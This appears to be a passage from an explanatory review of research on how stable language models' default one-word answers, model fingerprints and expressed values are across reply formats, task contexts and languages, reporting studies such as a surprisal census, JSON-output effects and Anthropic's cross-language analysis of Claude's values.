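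Mistral Nemo and WizardLM-2 lose more than one bit each, while Anthropic's Fable 5 loses nothing. WizardLM-2 still scores 1.95, about twice its score at temperature 0, probably because when a model's answers are this scattered, the most frequent of eight draws is often not the most probable answer.

Fable 5 answered *gouda* for a cheese and *mango* for a fruit in all eight runs. It gave something other than the most common answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for Sonnet 5 from the same company. The gap between their scores is far too large to be due to chance, and it reappeared in the second round, at 0.47 bits.

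Even a perfectly stable default may not be unique to one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also said *mango* eight times out of eight. *Mango* made up about 13% of all fruit answers, roughly what 13 or 14 of the 105 models would produce if they never named another fruit. Almost none of Fable 5's answers were unique to it, but its combination of unusual choices across many categories might distinguish it.

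Many current models can either reason before answering or reply at once, a setting that users rarely see. The census used each route's default. Switching reasoning off in 25 models that allow this raised their average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with the default setting. The average increase of 0.56 bits is almost exactly the gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in the main census. Perhaps reasoning lets a model compare several trees and settle on the safest one.

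### Shared second choices

When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. *Mustard* made up 91% of the condiments other than *ketchup*, *Tesla* 95% of the inventors other than *Edison*, and *broccoli* 83% of the vegetables other than *carrot*.

Percentages of such small remainders can exaggerate the consensus. Only about 66 of the 828 vegetable answers were something other than *carrot*, and about 55 of those were *broccoli*. Seven models that always said *broccoli* could account for those 55. But the pattern recurs in many categories, and *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes something similar in an experiment by Cody Collier. Collier asked 65 models everyday questions, such as which book would change the user's life. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models moved to the same second answer.

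Asking for something unusual also has limited effect. Together, the 44 models in the earlier version of the census named four different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one. *Durian* and *rambutan* made up 78% of the answers to the request for an unusual fruit.

Models differ in how often they go beyond these second choices. When Claude Opus 4.5 didn't give the top answer, 82% of the words it gave instead were the second or third most common for their category. The figure was 65% for Fable 5 and only 18% for Phi-4.

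This complicates the search for family resemblances. Two models might both answer *gouda* because they share training data, or because both avoid *cheddar* and take the next most common cheese. Parikh allowed for this by comparing the real answers with shuffled ones. The shuffling swapped an answer ranked second or third in its category only for another ranked second or third, and a rarer answer only for another rare one. This preserved each model's general tendency to avoid common answers but removed any preference for particular words.

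Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 had a relative as their closest match in unusual answers, compared with about 43 in the shuffled data. This suggests that models from the same family share particular rare words, beyond a common level of conventionality. After Parikh allowed for those general tendencies, none of the 5,460 possible pairs of models stood out individually. Two models share too few rare answers in 96 questions for such a test to detect much, so the pattern across dozens of models isn't yet enough to show that two particular models are related.

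### From one Claude release to the next

Claude models became more conventional for a while, and then some became less so. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest in the census, scored 2.29 bits, and Opus 4.5 scored 1.00, the lowest of all 105 models. Scores for later releases vary a good deal.

| Line | Scores in bits, in order of version |
|---|---|
| Opus | 1.32 (4.1), 1.00 (4.5), 1.14 (4.6), 1.12 (4.7), 1.21 (4.8), 1.67 (5), 1.35 (5.5) |
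| Sonnet | 1.35 (4.5), 1.44 (4.6), 1.19 (5), 1.98 (5.5) |
| Fable | 1.76 (5), 1.30 (5.1) |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among the larger ones, Sonnet became much less conventional between versions 5 and 5.5, while Fable became more conventional between 5 and 5.1. A company or product line is therefore a poor guide to how conventional its next model will be.

In the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, newer models generally gave more conventional answers, but the mix of small and large models also changed between releases. Parikh found no clear trend across the six main families when comparing only models of a similar class. DeepSeek's answers became more conventional in some releases and less conventional in others. A later section uses two DeepSeek models to examine the effect of training.

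### "Gemstone" and "precious stone"

Changing one noun in a prompt can make models' answers much more uniform. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, the answers were *diamond* (30%), *sapphire* (27%), *ruby* (21%) and *emerald* (14%). When the request was for "a precious stone", as in the American norms, 88% of the answers were *diamond*. The 88% figure comes from only the 44 earlier models, but their most common gemstone in July had been *sapphire*, so the mix of models can't be the main reason for the difference.

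The choice between these two terms seems to matter less for people. Zheng and colleagues asked Australians for precious stones, whereas Banks and Connell had asked British participants for gemstones. How often people listed each stone still correlated at .916 between the two countries, the highest correlation of any category compared. This is a looser test than comparing one-word answers, because it counts every stone on a person's list and could miss a change in which one came first. But it suggests that the two terms bring much the same stones to mind.

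The change in *sapphire* between July and autumn looks less important given that a small change in wording can move *diamond* by more than 50 percentage points. Two answers so close together can also swap places by chance. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tests an even smaller change, keeping 31 of the questions and altering only the reply format.

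## The same questions asked in a different format or setting

Software that uses a language model often needs the answer as structured data instead of a sentence. In JSON, a common format for this, the answer *oak* might appear as {"word": "oak"}. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh took 31 questions and 44 models from the July census and replaced "Reply with one word only" with a request for JSON. He also tried two other labeled formats, XML and YAML, as well as CSV (a plain-text spreadsheet) and a word in square brackets. Each model answered each question four times per format.

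The models gave more conventional answers in JSON than in ordinary chat, whereas a person would presumably name the same tree on a form as in conversation. Mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 bits in JSON. Parikh scored each model's JSON answers against other models' JSON answers, so the fall means that the models agreed with each other more in JSON.

| Requested reply | Change in mean surprisal, in bits | *Serendipity* as a share of answers to "Pick a word" |
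|---|---|---|
| One word | | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The changes in surprisal exclude models that produced the requested format less than 90% of the time, because their malformed replies can look like unusual answers. The effects of JSON, XML and square brackets are statistically significant, but those of YAML and CSV are not.

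Parikh suspects that post-training causes most of the effect. Developers train models to reply in JSON and XML so that the models can operate other software, whereas models mostly read YAML and CSV. That can't be the whole explanation, because YAML increased the share of *serendipity* as much as JSON did. Square brackets had the opposite effect, which is unexplained, though they may make the request look like a playful fill-in-the-blank exercise.

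Each format had only one wording, which is a weakness given how much the results for "precious stone" and "gemstone" differed. However, the requests for all four data formats used the label "word", and only two of them had a reliable effect.

The JSON format mostly made already popular answers more common. The most common answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 questions. It changed for insects (*ant* to *butterfly*), board games (*chess* to *Monopoly*) and dances (*salsa* to *tango*), where the original top answer had been weak.

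Scores fell most for models with unusual answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already conventional, fell by only 0.05. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on any retest, but the census score is so reliable that this would account for only about 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's fall. Six models changed by more than chance would explain, and all six moved towards the common answers.

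Thirteen models' scores rose, but a model's score can rise when only other models' answers change. In the earlier cheese example, *gouda* scored 2.2 bits. If three of the four *gouda* answers from other models became *cheddar*, a model that still answered *gouda* would score 3.5 bits. Llama 4 Maverick's rise of 0.56 bits seems to come partly from changes in other models' answers, since its own answers changed less than most models' did.

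### Defaults that depend on the format

The four-answer data suggested 144 stable defaults. Four answers are too few to confirm a default, because a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it four times in a row about 24% of the time. Parikh therefore collected 20 new answers in chat and 20 in JSON for every suspected default, all in a single run.

The defaults recurred in chat, where the median default made up 90% of the new answers. Switching to JSON significantly changed 76 of the 144 defaults (53%), though by Parikh's estimate of the error rate, about one in ten of those 76 could be a false positive. In 29% of cases, the model reverted completely to the most common answer. Some of the other 68 defaults may also have changed, since a drop from 20 out of 20 answers to 16 would not be statistically significant (p = .11).

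JSON also created some defaults that Claude Fable 5 never gave in chat when asked the same questions. In JSON, it always answered *cerulean* when asked for a colour, and it answered *carpenter* 90% of the time when asked for an occupation.

Sampling noise can't explain the *cerulean* result. If the format made no difference, the 20 *cerulean* answers would be scattered at random among the 40 draws. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 draws out of 40, and only two put every *cerulean* in the same format, so the odds are about one in 69 billion. That is too unlikely to be chance, even though this is one of the most striking cases among more than a thousand combinations of model and question.

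A hidden drop in temperature can't explain it either, because *cerulean* clearly wasn't Fable's most likely answer in chat. Across all the models, the number of different answers in four draws barely fell, from about 1.7 in chat to 1.6 in JSON. It fell more for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2.2 to 1.7, so narrower sampling may account for some of that model's lower score.

Fable keeps other defaults in both formats. When asked for a fruit, it answered *mango* 20 times out of 20 in chat and 19 times in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra also answered *mango* every time in chat, but always answered *apple* in JSON. Two models can therefore give the same answer in one format but not in another.

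Parikh concludes that "a model's character is indexed to the channel it is asked through", and that researchers should describe a model's defaults separately for each format. The results support this for one-word answers. A preference for *cerulean* may or may not count as "character", depending on whether it goes along with anything else the model does.

### The same choice within different tasks

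People also ask models to make choices in the course of a larger task, such as writing an essay. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) call this task the deployment context. They compared four contexts (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) with a neutral version that had no task.

In the first experiment, five models chose between pairs of countries. Four of the questions were subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two were factual, such as which has a higher life expectancy. A line at the top of the prompt introduced the task, and a line after the two options told the model to reason as part of that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The 15 countries formed 105 pairs, and each model was given every pair 20 times in both orders for each question and context, for a total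 of 126,000 prompts.

Trhlik and colleagues then compared every pair of contexts, separately for each model and question. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context (33 of 60 comparisons) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (15 of 60). They also tested how rewording the prompt and changing the temperature affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices.

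| What changed | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 60 | 22 (37%) |
| Wording | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) |

Temperature had no more effect than chance would produce, and wording had three significant results out of 30, which is not much more than chance. These percentages measure how often a change was detectable, not how large it was. The gap in average rank between countries of the Global North and the Global South moved by 1.9 places on the subjective questions and 0.4 on the factual ones.

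Much of the change also had a consistent direction. Compared with their own averages across contexts, all five models ranked Global South countries higher when writing a vlog and Global North countries higher when there was no task. Sampling noise would not shift every model the same way. But because all the models share this change, it is evidence about the context rather than about any one model.

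The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as receiving a million dollars or saving 100 elephants. Trhlik and colleagues had models choose between every pair of outcomes and calculated a utility score for each, which is higher the more often a model prefers it. The order of the 50 outcomes was much the same in every context, with an average rank correlation of .96. This is partly because some comparisons are easy, such as receiving money versus owing it.

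The ratios between utilities were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, so a ratio of 2 in one context could be nearly 5 in another. Some of this variation is estimation error, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true ratio is the same in all of them.

Some individual rankings also changed with the context in ways that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

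A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects such a post to contain, much as models that talked like a supervillain chose black as their favourite colour. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. Leaving out the task may not avoid the problem. In the utility experiment, the neutral version was the second most different from the others, after Reddit. A bare request for one word may likewise be another context.

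### Repeatable answers that still change

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave models a personality questionnaire before and after telling them to imagine a situation. The situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as divorce or unemployment. They tested four models and two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, which run a model inside a larger program.

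They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a form of reliability that separates two sources of error:

ICC = σ²(target) / [σ²(target) + σ²(run) + σ²(error)].

When the same model takes a test repeatedly, the targets are presumably its different traits or answers. The second term is variation between whole runs, such as every score being higher on one run than on another. The third is the remaining noise. If the three variances were 8, 1 and 1, the coefficient would be 0.8. Yu and colleagues use a guideline under which values below 0.50 are poor, those from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, those from 0.75 to 0.90 good, and those above 0.90 excellent.

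| System | No situation, one run | No situation, average of several runs | With a situation, one run | With a situation, average of several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The averages are more reliable because noise cancels over several runs. If one run has a reliability of 0.67, the average of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.67 / (1 + 4 × 0.67), or about 0.91.

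Adding a situation lowered every figure, but usually only slightly. The averages would have been high anyway, because Yu and colleagues automatically repeated any test whose averaged coefficient was 0.8 or lower. The prompts that described a situation also included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which may have made it more likely to repeat those answers. But they also included a statement that the place and event might influence its thoughts, which may have had the opposite effect.

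These coefficients measure whether runs under the same conditions agree, so they can stay high even if a situation changes the scores. AutoGen had the highest single-run coefficient when given a situation, 0.91, yet its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, on a scale with a maximum of 60. Some summary tables in *PTCBENCH* give much smaller changes, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a system's answers can clearly be repeatable within each situation and still differ between situations.

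### Is a disposition a constant or a pattern?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what this kind of variation means in people. In a 1929 summer camp study, Theodore Newcomb recorded how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations. As Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, the average correlation between situations was only about .14, so a boy's behaviour in one situation barely predicted his behaviour in another.

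One approach treats a disposition as a constant level and estimates it by averaging over many situations. Any change between situations is then either noise or an effect the situation has on everyone. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies this standard to language models. On this view, a profile driven by a trait should reappear when the items, framing or task change, and only such a profile meaningfully describes a model.

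The other response is to look for the disposition in the changes. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards those who have power over him, while the other does the opposite. If each pattern persists, it is a fact about the person that the average doesn't show, in the form "if this situation, then that behaviour".

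*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a way to test whether a disposition is a constant level of behaviour or an if-then pattern across situations. The method converts each person's behaviour in a situation into standard deviations above or below the group's average for that situation, which removes the situation's average effect. If a disposition is a constant level, the remaining variation in a person's scores across situations is only noise, and the pattern on one set of occasions should on average have zero correlation with the pattern on another. If a disposition is an if-then pattern, the same variation should recur on both sets of occasions.

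Observers at a six-week summer camp watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded how each child behaved when a peer teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than others when a peer approached him in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. The average correlation between a child's patterns on two sets of occasions was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk.

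All four averages were significantly above zero, so the constant-level account is incomplete. But the patterns are only moderately stable, and newer research found similar figures. *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics* combines five studies of 952 people in everyday life. It reports an average reliability of .47 and a short-term stability of .43 for how strongly a person's behaviour and feelings depend on features of the situation.

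The constant-level account predicts that a new setting may change language models' scores but should not change their ranking. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found this in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in 20 models. Changing the role or topic could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

Trhlik and colleagues found less agreement across contexts when they scored texts by nine models for emotion and personality. The models' rankings in the five contexts had an average Kendall's W of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of contexts. However, the models' scores were so close that small changes could alter their ranking.

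Fable and Terra are harder to fit into the constant-level account. Both always answered *mango* in chat, but only Terra switched to *apple* in JSON. The if-then account allows for this difference, but it needs to predict more than each model repeating its answers, because otherwise any change could count as a pattern.

Repeating the same JSON prompt is too easy a test. Fable's 20 *cerulean* answers all came from one prompt and one set of probabilities, whereas the children's patterns recurred on different occasions over a summer. A better test would reword the request for JSON, or have the model pass the colour to another program. If Fable then stopped answering *cerulean*, "if JSON, then *cerulean*" would be the wrong description of its disposition.

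Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for if-then patterns inside two models with 8 billion parameters. They identified neurons whose activity differed between prompts that assigned opposite personalities, and found that questions on similar topics activated similar groups of these neurons. This is weak evidence of a disposition, since similar questions contain similar words and the prompts had supplied the personalities.

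*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a proper test. Its 3,200 scenarios cover 20 kinds of behaviour, such as taking financial risks or being organised. In each scenario, the model had one of four roles: deciding what it would do itself, advising someone on everyday life, advising on a task, or carrying out the task. A model's profiles on two halves of the scenarios for the same role correlated at .93 on average. Between roles, the average correlation was .76, and individual correlations ranged from .37 to .97.

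The two halves contained different scenarios, so the .93 can't be explained by repetition of the same prompts alone. Noise alone doesn't explain the lower correlation between roles either, since profiles this reliable could have correlated at about .96 if the role made no difference. But both figures may be high partly because all the models have similar profiles, for example if they all tend to be organised and avoid risks. Subtracting the average profile for each role, as Mischel and Shoda did for each situation at the camp, would show how much of the pattern is specific to each model.

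## The same questions asked in different languages

Translating a request changes nearly every token a model reads, so it is a harder test of a disposition than a new role or reply format. It also makes the answers harder to compare, because someone has to decide whether an animal name given in English means the same thing as one given in Chinese. Numbers avoid this problem, and much of the best evidence on language comes from asking models for a number.

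### A fingerprint made of one-word answers

In July 2026, 165 models available through OpenRouter answered ten one-word requests in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each at temperature 1. The requests covered random and favourite numbers and colours, words, animals, cities and a coin flip. Each model's fingerprint consists of 40 distributions of answers, one for each request in each language. The fingerprints were meant to help customers check that a reseller is supplying the model they paid for, which they otherwise have no easy way to do.

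The median entropy of a distribution was 1.00 bit, the same as for two equally common answers, and the most frequent answer typically made up 71% of the answers. In about 2,040 of the 6,600 possible distributions, the model gave the same answer every time.

The distance between two models is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers to the same request in the same language, averaged over the requests. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is the average of them, the divergence is

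JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2,

where H is entropy in bits. For example, when asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Opus 4 mostly answered 73 or 42, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. The entropies are 1.42 and 2.13 bits, and mixing the two sets of answers gives 2.25 bits. The divergence is therefore about 2.25 − 1.77, or 0.48.

That is a typical distance between two models. On a single request, the median divergence was 0.489 between half of one model's answers and half of another's, compared with 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers. The 0.075 is mostly sampling noise, since two samples of 15 from one distribution over four answers would differ by about 0.07 on average.

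Fingerprints also partly indicate which family a model belongs to. When each model was matched to its nearest neighbour, the neighbour came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method correctly identified 90% of GPT models but only 58% of Claude models. An Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to some Qwen models than to any Llama model, so the method can miss known relationships.

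A customer checking whether a service is supplying the right model has to choose how large a distance to tolerate. Lowering the limit means rejecting more genuine models but accepting fewer wrong ones. At the limit where both errors were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. This equal error rate corresponds to wrongly rejecting about 12 of the 165 models. The rate was 10.6% with only eight of the 40 distributions and 23.3% with one.

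The company running a model makes some difference to its answers. When two companies ran the same model, the median distance between their copies, averaged over the requests, was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. About 29% of the pairs of copies were further apart than expected from this pattern, perhaps because a company had compressed or updated its copy.

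At temperature 0, the answer was always the same in 90.4% of cases when one company ran the model, but in only 84.5% when answers from several companies were pooled. Copies of a model run by different companies can therefore each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other. The tests measured stability over a short period, not over months. They also left out models that always reason before answering, and Parikh's census showed that reasoning affects how conventional a model's answers are.

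These distances only compare answers given in the same language, so they don't show whether a model keeps its answers when the language changes. For example, a model that always answered 23 in English and 67 in Chinese would be easy to recognise in both languages.

Two newer identification studies also leave open whether a model's habits carry over from one language to another. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models for 294 integers in a single reply, using Chinese, Japanese and English prompts. Their classifier identified the model correctly from one reply 92.72% of the time without being told the prompt's language. But it had seen replies from all three languages in training, so it could have learned each model's habits in each language separately. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) identifies models from longer texts in English, Persian and Mandarin,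 one language at a time.

### The same model in English and Chinese

Two pages on a vendor's website, *Claude Opus 4 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) and *GPT-4o Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), republish the July answers in English and Chinese. Applying the formula above to their counts gives the distance between each model's English and Chinese answers.

| Request | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
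| Random number, 1 to 10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Favourite number | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Random colour | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Random number, 1 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Random city | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Random animal | 0.92 | about 0.6 |

Two samples of 30 from the same distribution would differ by roughly 0.04 with four possible answers and 0.1 with nine, so several of these distances are little more than noise. The animal answers differ by more than noise would explain. Opus 4 answered *elephant* 24 times out of 30 in English and never in Chinese, where it gave *otter* and *kangaroo* ten times each. Its usual city changed from Barcelona in English to Tokyo in Chinese. GPT-4o favoured Tokyo and Paris in both languages.

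Opus 4's choice of random numbers seems to depend partly on the language. It answered 73 in 17 of 30 draws in English but in only seven draws in Chinese, where 42 was the most common answer. Chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. The same few numbers appear in both languages, so the language seems to have changed how often the model picked each number rather than which numbers it picked from.

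The comparison also depends on whether different words for the same animal are counted together. The published table for GPT-4o lists two Chinese words for *elephant* separately, one with four answers and the other with two. Together they make *elephant* the second most common animal, after *lion*. Merging them lowers the entropy of the Chinese answers from 3.60 to about 3.42 bits, still far above the 1.18 bits in English.

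The word "favourite" also makes a clear difference. Opus 4 gave 7 as its favourite number 23 times out of 30 in English, but never gave 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. This may be partly because the request for a favourite had no upper limit of 100, since Opus 4 always answered 7 when the range was 1 to 10. These pages have no such comparison for colours. They describe blue as each model's "favorite color", but the count comes from the request for a random colour.

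Some answers barely change between languages. *Claude Sonnet 5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5, when asked for a number from 1 to 100, answered 47 in 28 of 30 English draws and all 30 Chinese ones. Opus 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max all usually give other numbers, so 47 is a better candidate for a stable default than 7, which all three models on these pages give most often when asked for a number from 1 to 10.

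Llama 3.2 1B shows the opposite pattern. *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the model's answers have an average entropy of almost zero, yet half of its coin flips are heads. This is possible only if it always answered heads in one language and tails in the other. If the question had been repeated in only one language, the answer would have looked like a fixed preference.

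### Random numbers in seven languages

In a larger comparison, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100 in Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each model answered for every combination of range and language 100 times at each of six temperatures, for a planned total of 75,600 answers.

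When asked for a number from 1 to 10, models usually answered 7, but the answer sometimes changed with the language. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 most often answered 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 8B most often answered 8 in Chinese and Russian. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 usually answered 3 in most languages but 1 in Japanese.

In other cases, the favourite number stayed the same but became less dominant. These are the shares of 7 among Gemini 2.0's answers from 1 to 10 at temperature 2:

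| English | Hindi | Russian | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 80% | 57% | 54% | 34% |

An experimenter working in English would have called 7 a near-certain answer, and one working in Japanese would have found several competing ones.

When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Llama 3.1 often gave numbers from 42 to 47 and from 81 to 87 in Chinese, English, French and Russian. It also gave numbers above 87 in Chinese and French, but not in English or Russian. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that both the shared patterns and the language-specific ones come from the training data.

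Changing a prompt's language doesn't always change the language in which a model reasons. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reasoned in English in about 70% of its replies and in the prompt's language in the rest. It generally kept to the prompt's language for Chinese and Spanish prompts, but mostly switched to English for French, Hindi, Japanese and Russian ones. Its reasoning in English was also four to six times as long as its reasoning in other languages.

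Coin-toss answers vary with language in newer models too. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in Chinese, English and Spanish, but leaned towards heads in French. GPT-5.1 was close to even in Chinese (54% to 46%) and highly skewed in French and Spanish. Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly among the integers from −10 to 10 in English but gave the same number every time in Chinese.

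### Personality questionnaires in two languages

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested directly whether a model can be recognised across languages. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, totalling 157 items, on personality, morality and related subjects. Each model completed the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, answering every item in a separate conversation.

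Most models gave highly repeatable answers within a language. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi K2 was less consistent. A model's runs in the same language were closer to each other than to its runs in the other language. Runs of different models were further apart than runs of the same model.

A classifier trained on some of the runs and tested on the others identified the correct model out of nine about 84% of the time at best, compared with 11% for guessing. The best result was 78% when Shao and colleagues trained it on English runs and tested it on Chinese ones, and 73% in the other direction. Most of what distinguishes these models therefore carries over between languages, even though their scores change. The cross-language figures may be slightly high because they are the best results among several classifiers.

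When asked in Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority, purity and extraversion, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. GPT-5.4's profile changed least, while the profiles of both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 changed more.

Some of this may come from which questions the models answered. If a model gave no valid answer in five attempts, Shao and colleagues recorded the item as unanswered. This happened for 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese, with a particularly large gap for Kimi K2 (34.06% and 6.45%). They calculated each trait score from the answered items only. If a model skipped the questions about parties in English but answered them in Chinese, its extraversion score could differ between the two languages even if its other answers were the same.

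The questions that a model declines to answer about itself also help to identify it. Given only which questions went unanswered, the classifiers identified the correct model 67% to 78% of the time within a language.

Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions. Much of the difference between models remained, but some scores changed. They used this version about two months after the first, so changes to the models could have contributed. Still, the result suggests that some of the difference between English and Chinese could arise from any change of wording.

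### The values Claude expresses in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. These conversations are closer to how most people use a model than questionnaires and number games are. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

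Claude labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy and brevity. A statistical method then reduced these values to four axes, based on which ones tend to occur together. One axis runs from warmth, which includes encouragement and positivity, to rigour, which includes accuracy and transparency. People may use Claude for different things in different languages, so Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

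| Axis | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth to brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour to execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's answers differed most between languages on warmth and rigour, and on candour and execution (giving a polished, confident result). In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality.

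The models also differed from each other. Averaged over languages, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. This difference is detectable in an average but would be hard to notice in a single reply.

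The four axes account for only about 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values that remains between conversations after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, also assigned the labels. If Sonnet labels a polite Hindi phrase as warm more readily than its English equivalent, the difference could come from the labelling. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

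This analysis compares different conversations, whereas the questionnaires translate the same request. Its adjustments can only remove differences that the labels capture. However, it shows how Claude behaves when nobody is testing it, and users could experience the differences in warmth.

### Translation, training text or culture

A model could answer differently in another language because of the translation, differences in its training data, or adaptation to the user's culture. Each explanation has some support.

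A translation may ask a slightly different question. In English, replacing "gemstone" with "precious stone" made *diamond* the nearly unanimous answer, and most translations change the meaning at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's coin tosses may be another example. French speakers normally say *pile ou face*, which puts tails first, whereas English and Spanish speakers put heads first. A model that tends to pick the second option would answer tails in English and Spanish and heads in French without any change in its disposition. This explanation depends on how the French prompt was worded, and reversing the two options would show whether it is right.

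Even with a perfect translation, a model's answers could differ between languages because the training text differs. People writing in Chinese mention different cities, animals and numbers from people writing in English, and a model may learn separate probabilities from each. This would explain why answers change even for random numbers, where the model has little reason to adapt to the user. The amount of text may also matter, since Anthropic suggests that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data.

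Cultural adaptation means the model treats the language of a question as a clue about the user and answers accordingly. Some adaptation would be reasonable, because people's colour associations differ between nations. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compares six languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and reports that the language of a request for advice affects the cultural context of the answer.

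But the changes often don't match the culture associated with the language. In Bajaj's experiment, models rarely chose red when prompted in Chinese. Llama preferred 8 in both Chinese and Russian, so the number's reputation for luck in China may not explain the preference. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared models in Chinese and English on tasks that reveal cultural differences in people. Changing the prompt language did not reliably reproduce those differences, and on a task about interpreting scenes it produced the opposite pattern.

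*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models may also recognise a user's culture without acting on it. For example, the correct answer to one of its test questions is 104 °F for an American user and 40 °C for a French user. If models fail to adapt to a user's culture even when it would be useful, adaptation is less likely to explain a change from *elephant* to *otter*.

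### An experiment to separate them

Comparing one English prompt with one Hindi prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because the wording, the language and the likely culture of the user all change together. An experiment needs to vary them separately.

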